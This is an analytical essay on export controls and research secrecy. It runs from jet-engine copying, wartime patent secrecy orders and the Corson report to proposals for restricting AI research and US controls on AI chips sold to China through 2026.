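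In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of calculations per second (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006). The new formula better reflected how scientific computers work, but it did not solve the problem of clusters, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) was still raising the limit ten years later. These rules are the nearest precedent for the performance thresholds the United States has applied to AI chips since 2022.

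### Why fighter engines are hard to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas leaving the back of the engine pushes the aircraft forward. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same engine weight, so designers of fighter engines use gas hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because cool air flows through tiny channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields their surface.

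Each blade also has to withstand enormous force as it spins. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers therefore grow each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, by drawing the mould slowly out of a furnace. An engineer with a stolen blade can measure its shape and analyse the alloy, but can't tell from it how fast the mould moved, what the mould was made of or how the maker learned to detect hidden defects. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Jet Engines?* (2018) calls this the thief's basic problem. Without trade secrets and skilled people, the thief has to develop the manufacturing process from scratch and may end up with inferior parts.

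China's experience supports this. It began by copying Soviet engines in the 1950s. In 1975 it bought a licence from Rolls-Royce to make the Spey, a British engine designed in the 1960s, and British engineers helped. A fully Chinese version was not ready until about 2003, partly because the government lost interest for years. In the late 1980s China began to develop its own fighter engine, the WS-10, reportedly after studying the core of the CFM56, an American-French airliner engine. Western governments stopped selling China arms after the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but Russia sold it complete engines. China used these in its new fighters, but its factories did not learn from them how to make the most difficult parts.

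China's WS-10 engine went into service around 2010 with serious reliability problems. China did not publicly display its most advanced fighter, the J-20, with Chinese engines until 2021. In the meantime, Chinese spies were still seeking foreign expertise. Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China in 2017, then asked him for details of the company's fan blades. Belgium arrested Xu in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2021.

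### Gilli and Gilli on the limits of imitation

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them now saves little time or money. They use China's fighter jets to challenge the belief, held by many scholars, that a rising power benefits from being behind in technology because it can copy what the leader spent years and fortunes discovering. On that view, globalisation and computer espionage should make copying easier still.

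They compare China with Germany before the First World War. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in 1906. Germany already had the steelworks, shipyards and gun factories to build similar ships, and had them in service by 1909. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and still had Russian engines. A modern fighter contains millions of parts and lines of code that affect one another, and a small error in any of them can ruin its performance. Much of the knowledge that prevents such errors is unwritten and spread among thousands of engineers and mechanics, so no single spy or defector could supply it.

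One objection is that Gilli and Gilli chose an exceptionally difficult product. Chinese firms took over much of the market in drones and car lidar within about ten years, and China's missile forces have also advanced quickly. These examples mainly limit where their argument applies, since a quadcopter is far simpler than a stealth fighter and its parts were already on sale.

A more serious objection is that the delay had other causes. For decades China spent little on engines, moved repeatedly from one project to another and left engine factories under the control of aircraft companies, which could buy Russian engines instead. It combined its engine makers into a separate state company only in 2016. If better funding and management brought faster progress, that would suggest they could overcome the engines' complexity. The Spey licence supports both explanations, because China took 28 years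 even with drawings and expert help, but made little effort in some of those years.

A military can also be dangerous with worse engines than its rival's. It can replace short-lived engines more often, build more aircraft or use long-range missiles to keep enemy fighters away. Even if stolen designs didn't let China catch up, they may have saved it from some expensive mistakes. Gilli and Gilli show that copying is much slower than many people assumed, but nobody can observe how long China would have taken without copying.

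The gap has since narrowed. China now makes its own engines for its main fighters. In 2023 an engineer from the state engine company said the WS-15, a more powerful engine designed for the J-20, was ready for mass production, and later photographs suggest that newer J-20s carry it. China does not publish how long these engines last or how often they fail, which are the qualities that depend most on manufacturing skill, so outsiders can't say whether the WS-15 equals the F119, the engine in the American F-22.

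China's dependence on foreign engines is clearer in airliners, whose engines have to run reliably for tens of thousands of hours. In 2025, half a century after China bought the Spey licence, its C919 airliner used LEAP engines from the same American-French partnership that built the CFM56, and a Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, was still in testing. The United States suspended exports of LEAP engines and parts for the C919 for about a month that year during a trade dispute.

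### Can one theory explain all three?

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), offer two variables for comparing such cases, which they use to explain why states agree to limit some military technologies but not others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on physical appearance, production methods, deployment patterns and how quickly someone can convert a civilian item. The second, which they call integration, is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technology with many uses is highly integrated.

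If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need close inspections to catch cheating. But if the technology is widespread, inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreement possible with little or no inspection, as with warships |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with close inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreements, as with cyber weapons |

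Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods because their uses changed. In the 1960s, for example, satellites had few uses and military types were distinct from civilian ones, and the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Later, civilian spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other satellites, which also made them possible weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. The Reagan administration reported in 1984 that it could not verify a ban without inspections that would reveal sensitive information about American space systems.

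Encryption, computers and jet engines are all outside this test, because Vaynman and Volpe cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and exclude components, propulsion and cryptography. They expect most of the excluded technologies to fall in the dead zone. If all three did, the theory would not explain why the controls on engines were so much more durable than those on encryption.

The theory also has to be adapted to export controls, because a government can refuse a licence without the buyer's agreement. Telling uses apart is a similar problem, since a licensing officer has to know what the buyer will do with a computer. Integration works differently, because refusing a sale does not risk the exporting country's secrets, but banning exports of a widely used product costs its firms a lot of business. Even a correct prediction about export controls would therefore be weak evidence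 for the mechanism that Vaynman and Volpe propose.

With that change, the two variables fit encryption and computers quite well. Military and civilian uses were always hard to tell apart. In 1950 this hardly mattered, because encryption had almost no civilian buyers. By the 1990s banks, shops and software companies needed it, and their lost sales gave them a strong reason to fight the controls. Supercomputers changed similarly, from rare laboratory machines to collections of the same processors that ran office computers. The timing fits too, since both sets of controls weakened as civilian use grew.

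Jet engines are a harder case. A finished fighter engine looks different from an airliner's, which has a much larger fan, so the United States could approve engines for the C919 and refuse them for the J-20. The knowledge behind the two kinds of engine overlaps more. The core of the CFM56 came from the engine of the B-1 bomber, and in 1972 the American government at first refused to let General Electric share the project with its French partner. It relented the following year on condition that General Electric build the cores in the United States and keep their technology from the French. The two variables can explain why the United States was able to restrict finished fighter engines without blocking civilian sales, but not why China failed for so long to reproduce engines it already had.

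A third variable, how much a buyer needs besides the item itself, explains this better. Users could download PGP and run it at once, and anyone with enough computers can do the same with open-weight AI models. Building a cluster required parts from ordinary shops and some skilled staff. A fighter engine required special factories and people with years of practice. Controls lasted better on the items that required more of the buyer. Three cases are far too few to prove a rule, though, and they differed in other ways, such as the number of countries that could supply the item.

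According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to consider three things before they control an emerging technology: its development in foreign countries, the effect of a control on its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. The munitions rules that once covered encryption had no such requirement.

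## Restricting research: secrecy orders, classification and the exemption for published science

Export controls mostly apply when a product or document is about to leave the country. A government can also act earlier, by forbidding researchers to publish a discovery or even to work on a subject. The United States has often banned publication, mainly of patents and nuclear physics, but since 1985 its policy has been to leave most university science unrestricted. Some AI researchers now want governments to ban part of their own field.

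### Sealed patents in the Second World War

A law of July 1940 allowed the US Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. From 1941, inventors who disobeyed risked two years in prison, and they had no right of appeal. Reviewers from four agencies read the applications. Any one of them could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it.

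*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports 11,182 secrecy orders by June 1945, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. Radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and fuel production were among the fields most affected. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

Officials sealed the more important inventions, so simply comparing sealed and unsealed patents would be misleading. Later patents cited the sealed ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross got around this problem by using the common end date, which meant that an invention sealed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one sealed in 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared sealed patents with others in the same field,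 then looked at how the difference changed as the secrecy period shortened. He also checked about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed but decided not to seal.

Among firms without contracts from OSRD, the wartime research office, sealed patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive later citations than sealed patents from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern. The loss was mainly in inventions from three to four years after the original, and then faded. Gross calls this a missing generation of follow-on invention, since other inventors eventually took up the sealed ideas.

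Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross found that the larger the share of a firm's wartime patent applications that officials had sealed, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in the affected field after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without OSRD contracts. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut back on research, because he would expect a switch to trade secrets to show up most clearly among large firms.

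To study commercial use, he searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from sealed patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence covers only one company, and customers may have bought similar products from others.

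The orders seem to have kept inventions out of print. Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from sealed patents. Use of the words from sealed patents jumped in 1945, when the orders ended, both in the text of other patents and in a large collection of digitised books.

That is good evidence of what the public could read, but much weaker evidence of what foreign governments knew. Gross left out the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The United States guarded it much more closely than an ordinary patent application, yet Soviet spies still obtained its secrets. Separate censorship and classification rules also applied during the war, so the patent orders don't fully explain the lack of public disclosure.

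Congress made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which gave inventors a right of appeal and limited orders to one year unless an agency renewed them. Officials have since used it much more sparingly, issuing 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000.

### Cryptographers and the hydrogen bomb

In 1978 the NSA used the 1951 law to have secrecy orders placed on two cryptography inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had developed in Seattle with their own money. The inventors complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months. Unlike most wartime inventors, Davida worked in an open academic field, where colleagues were publishing similar ideas and had no reason to stop.

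In the early 1980s the NSA turned to a voluntary arrangement in which cryptographers sent it their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse them.

Nuclear weapons come under a stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about their design and manufacture secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Lawyers call this information "born secret". In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and drew on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

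The ban lasted six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court has ruled on whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment.

The lawsuit drew far more attention to the article. It also confirmed to readers that Morland was at least partly right, since the government was very unlikely to sue over a wrong guess. But a reader still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb, which takes plutonium or enriched uranium, special factories and a working atomic bomb to set it off. Controls on those materials have done much more to limit the number of nuclear powers than keeping the general idea secret.

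### The Corson report

By the early 1980s, American officials were worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, traces the public debate to a January 1982 speech by Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA. Corson then led a 19-member panel that studied the problem. The panel included a former director of the NSA and received secret briefings from intelligence agencies.

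The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a lot of American technology, but very little of it from open science. The Soviets had obtained equipment mostly through legal purchases, illegal trade and espionage. The report found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss.

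It was more concerned with know-how, the kind of unwritten skill that made jet engines hard to copy. A visiting scientist can learn production steps that no journal article contains by spending a year in a chip laboratory, but very little by only walking past the equipment.

The panel therefore recommended leaving most university research completely open and classifying the small amount that would soon lead to military products. People often sum up this approach as high walls around small areas. For the few cases in between, it would allow limited restrictions only if a technology met four conditions:

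- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or was a dual-use technology involving production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other friendly sources had equally secure controls.

Even then, the restrictions would be mild. The government could bar nationals of certain countries from a project it funded and ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish.

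The panel argued for "security by accomplishment", the idea that a country that shares its science can stay ahead by inventing faster, because open criticism catches errors early and attracts good people to a field. Its example was the transistor, which spread through American industry after its inventors' employer shared the technology freely in the early 1950s. A Defense Science Board task force set up in 1969 had already estimated that the Pentagon could benefit from reducing the amount of scientific and technical information it classified by as much as 90 percent.

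This argument assumed that American industry would turn new science into products faster than the rival country would. That was a safe assumption about the Soviet Union, but it is much weaker today because China makes most of the world's consumer drones and car lidar. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reconsidered the question for the National Science Foundation. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), its report, judged the old principles still valid but warned that China was steering basic research towards military needs and restricting what left the country.

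### What the exemption for published research covers

President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach on 21 September 1985 in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the funding agency is supposed to classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. If the research is not classified, the agency may not restrict it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

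That exception covers export law. According to Physics Today, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, reminded agencies in a covering memorandum that they could still use export laws to control unclassified information. But the export rules contain matching exemptions, so published information and the results of fundamental research generally need no licence, even if the researcher shares them with a foreign student.

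A university can lose the exemption by accepting a contract that limits publication or who may take part. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) explains that the work may then no longer count as fundamental research. The project can then need export licences for foreign members of the team. The exemption covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. A laboratory still can't freely show a foreign student a company's confidential, controlled design, and it still needs a licence to ship a controlled instrument abroad.

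The exemption for published information lets the owner of an idea decide whether the government can control it. If a company publishes a production method that it would have needed a licence to show to one foreign engineer, the export rules for dual-use technology generally stop applying to the method. This is odd but has some logic, since a licence can't protect information that is already public, and American courts strongly protect publication.

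Restrictions imposed after a field has opened can set research back. The National Research Council describes the case of wireless sensor networks, small devices that measure their surroundings and share the results by radio. DARPA funded the idea in the mid-1990s, and a lively academic field grew around it. When the agency later moved to classify or restrict the technology, academic work on its security uses declined. Researchers kept developing sensor networks for science with National Science Foundation money. This is only one example, from a committee that heard many complaints from universities, but it resembles what Gross found among firms with sealed patents.

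NSDD-189 does not cover research that companies pay for themselves, which now includes most leading AI research. The government can classify its own information and work done for it, but outside nuclear weapons it has no general power to classify what a private company discovers with its own money. It can keep a patent application secret, but a company can avoid this by not applying.

### The H5N1 papers

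Classification and export rules have mainly covered engineering and the physical sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*. Biologists have relied more on self-regulation. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. The US government had funded the work as unclassified fundamental research, so it had no simple way to stop publication.

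In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the methods, and that the methods go only to people with a good reason to see them. But nobody had a working system for deciding who could see the methods or for sending them safely across borders. Flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay.

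The board reversed itself in March after reading revised versions of the papers. It supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed them by several months but kept nothing secret. Afterwards the United States began to review certain risky experiments before funding them, when officials have more choices than they do once a paper is finished.

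### Applying this to AI

The Corson panel's instructions named artificial intelligence as one of the fields it might examine (National Academies, 1982). American AI research was then mostly academic and openly published. Companies kept publishing openly when they took over the field, as Google did with the transformer in 2017, but they have since become much more secretive. In its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it, citing both competition and safety.

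Commercial secrecy is a weak substitute for a security control. A company keeps secrets to protect its profits, so it can stop whenever publishing becomes more useful, for example to recruit researchers. Staff also take what they know to new employers, and some competitors prefer to publish. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a detailed account of how it was trained.

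An unpublished American training method would probably meet the Corson panel's first two conditions, because AI develops quickly and training is a kind of production technique. The method might also give a rival a real military benefit. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, since Chinese laboratories are only some months behind and develop good methods of their own. Keeping one method secret could preserve a lead for a while, but others would probably find something similar.

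*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. In it, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Peter Barnett, draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to build it safely. They fear that superintelligence built before then would kill everyone.

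The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research on better general training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. An international body would class each kind of restricted research as either monitored or prohibited. Member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

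The case for restricting ideas as well as computers is partly arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The upper limit in the draft is 100 times the lower one, so the time for progress to cancel that difference is:

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²². A group of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can do that computation in about a week. Officials would have to keep lowering the limits until they were watching ordinary consumer computers. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computing needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

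They also argue that enforcement is feasible because the field depends on few people. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Most researchers want to obey the law and have a normal career, so a ban on funding and publication could slow the field even if some people ignored it. Gross's wartime evidence supports this, since sealed inventions stayed out of print and firms left the affected fields.

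The wartime orders, though, were much easier to enforce than an AI ban would be. They applied to finished inventions that firms had voluntarily described to a government office during a war. Enforcing an AI ban would mean finding ideas that researchers had every reason to hide, in China as well as the United States. The ban would matter most for methods that run on a few ordinary computers, because methods that need huge data centres are easier to control through the chips. But it would also be weakest there, since such a method might involve only a handful of people, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Tens of millions of people may already have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

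The restrictions would probably do more damage outside AI than the negligible amount Scher and colleagues expect. A rule against developing better AI chips would affect an industry with about a million employees, and many improvements in chip-making also benefit phones and cars. JASON found that projects within one subfield can carry very different risks, which is a reason to judge them one at a time. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments aren't ready to do it. Their case depends on the danger of extinction being large enough to justify the harm, so someone who thinks the danger is far smaller could accept all their arithmetic and still reject the treaty.

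Another objection is that secrecy would slow the research meant to make AI safe. The Corson panel's point about open criticism applies here, because outside researchers can't easily find faults in a training method they have never seen. Safety research is also hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human judgments, partly as safety work, and the method later helped turn language models into popular products.

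Supporters of a halt can reply that what matters is how much safety work gets done before dangerous AI arrives. If restrictions halved the pace of safety research but cut the pace of capabilities research by 90%, researchers would finish five times as much safety work before AI reached any given level. This is a good answer if nearly everyone obeys. But if the restrictions mainly constrained open academic researchers while a few secret projects continued, safety work could slow more than capabilities research, and the halt would make things worse.

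Controlled sharing might reduce the damage. Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on invention when the sealed patents belonged to OSRD contractors, who could ask permission to show their work to trusted partners. The contractors also had the government as a customer, so sharing may not fully explain the result. AI companies could similarly show unpublished methods to vetted safety researchers, but the H5N1 dispute suggests they would need to decide who qualifies before an urgent case comes up.

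## Export controls on AI chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than training methods because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, while a method can be sent abroad by email. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted chip exports to China to limit its computing power. Chinese companies now have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models are only some months behind.

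### Who can make an AI chip

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips on the market but has no factory. Google and Amazon also design chips. All three rely on TSMC in Taiwan, which prints billions of transistors on each processor. The processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make almost all of this memory.

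Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. They use extreme ultraviolet light, which ASML produces by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines keep it in a vacuum and direct it with exceptionally smooth mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Chipmakers could use the technology in mass production only around 2019, after about twenty years of development. That year the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back the licence for the first sale to China.

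SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older ASML machines and exposes each fine layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC first sold in 2018. According to press reports in December 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine by early that year. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. As with jet engines, much of the skill needed to build such a machine is unwritten, and here it is also spread among hundreds of suppliers.

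American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American software or equipment. TSMC uses both, so the US government can stop it from selling chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer.

### Thresholds and redesigned chips

The rules of 7 October 2022 defined a controlled chip by two measures. The first, later named total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. BIS set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second measure was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Clusters of ordinary machines had made the computer thresholds of the 1990s ineffective, and slow connections between AI chips make a cluster less useful for training.

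A chip needed an export licence only if it reached both the limit on processing performance and the limit on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links, left the processors unchanged and sold the modified chips to China.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
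| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The company's paper reported 2,788,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. In testimony to the House science committee, the think tank analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that this figure covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary.

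In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and controlled any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also set lower limits that took account of the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips instead. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the H20 had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power but was arguably better than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, at running trained models. The H20's memory was very fast, and a model has to read its weights from memory to produce each word. BIS had limited arithmetic power, which matters most for training, but not memory speed, which matters most for running a model. China bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025.

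The 2022 rules also restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS did not require licences for deemed exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, so Chinese engineers in the United States could keep working with the newly controlled technology. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted their own equipment makers. In return, the United States exempted countries with matching controls from parts of its December 2024 update, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. That update also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. By then, Chinese firms had had more than two years since the first chip rules to stockpile it.

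### Sales stop and start again

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences to export the H20 to China, then reversed itself in July. By then the Chinese government was less interested in the chip and restricted its import. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

BIS put that decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule moved chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog. The H200 meets both conditions, while Nvidia's newer B200 fails both. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists the other terms, including a 25 percent tariff, independent testing and a 50 percent cap on volume. Chinese companies then waited several months for permission to order the chips,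 and could order them only for certain institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

That same month the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict China's access to American chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued that the two moves sent mixed signals about American aims. They seem hard to reconcile, since the first allows a company to buy powerful chips and the second would stop it from renting them.

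Chinese companies could also buy chips for their subsidiaries abroad. BIS had required licences for such sales since November 2023, and a broader rule later absorbed this requirement. When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the broader rule, companies became unsure whether such sales still needed licences (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did (Quartz, 2026).

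### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS's 2009 advice on internet computing generally allowed this. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the House bill of January 2026 as an attempt to give BIS clear authority over such services.

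The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with remote access by regulating the chips in the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. The same requirement applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

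"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, counting linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In terms of H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly half the usual estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The limit therefore allows a good deal of business use and small-scale research. A developer could try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers, although training one model across separate sites is difficult.

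Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", so the rule's treatment of existing contracts may be challenged in court.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. This exemption makes oversight easier but gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which may encourage the five countries' governments to look for other suppliers.

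The third part concerns foreign chip factories. In 2024 investigators found TSMC silicon in AI processors from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying it. Another Chinese designer had placed the order. A factory has trouble detecting this kind of deception because it works from a circuit layout and relies on the customer to say what the chip is for (CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*). Since 2025 factories have had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is controlled. The November rule allows fewer kinds of evidence to rebut that presumption if the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country.

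BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, and will accept them until January 2027. It announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

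### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, publishes the most detailed public figures. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China discloses little about its data centres, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds.

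The share could also have fallen because American companies spent far more on data centres, so limits on Chinese production are better evidence that the controls worked. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. CFR also arrived at about 4 percent for 2026, assuming that Huawei would make two million chips that year, which CFR considers very aggressive. Weak demand can't explain such low output, since Chinese developers pay a premium for smuggled chips.

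Chinese suppliers have still gained ground at home. They delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated performance. The best Chinese chip is now about a third as fast as the best Western one, up from about a tenth in 2018 (Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). China now has more trouble making enough of these chips than designing them.

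Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In December 2025 DeepSeek attributed its new model's narrower world knowledge to having used less training compute. The next month Justin Lin, then technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Developers have some reason to blame chips for their shortcomings, but these remarks are also awkward for a government that promotes technological independence. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is more optimistic. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that he has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70 percent self-sufficiency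 across the chip supply chain by 2028.

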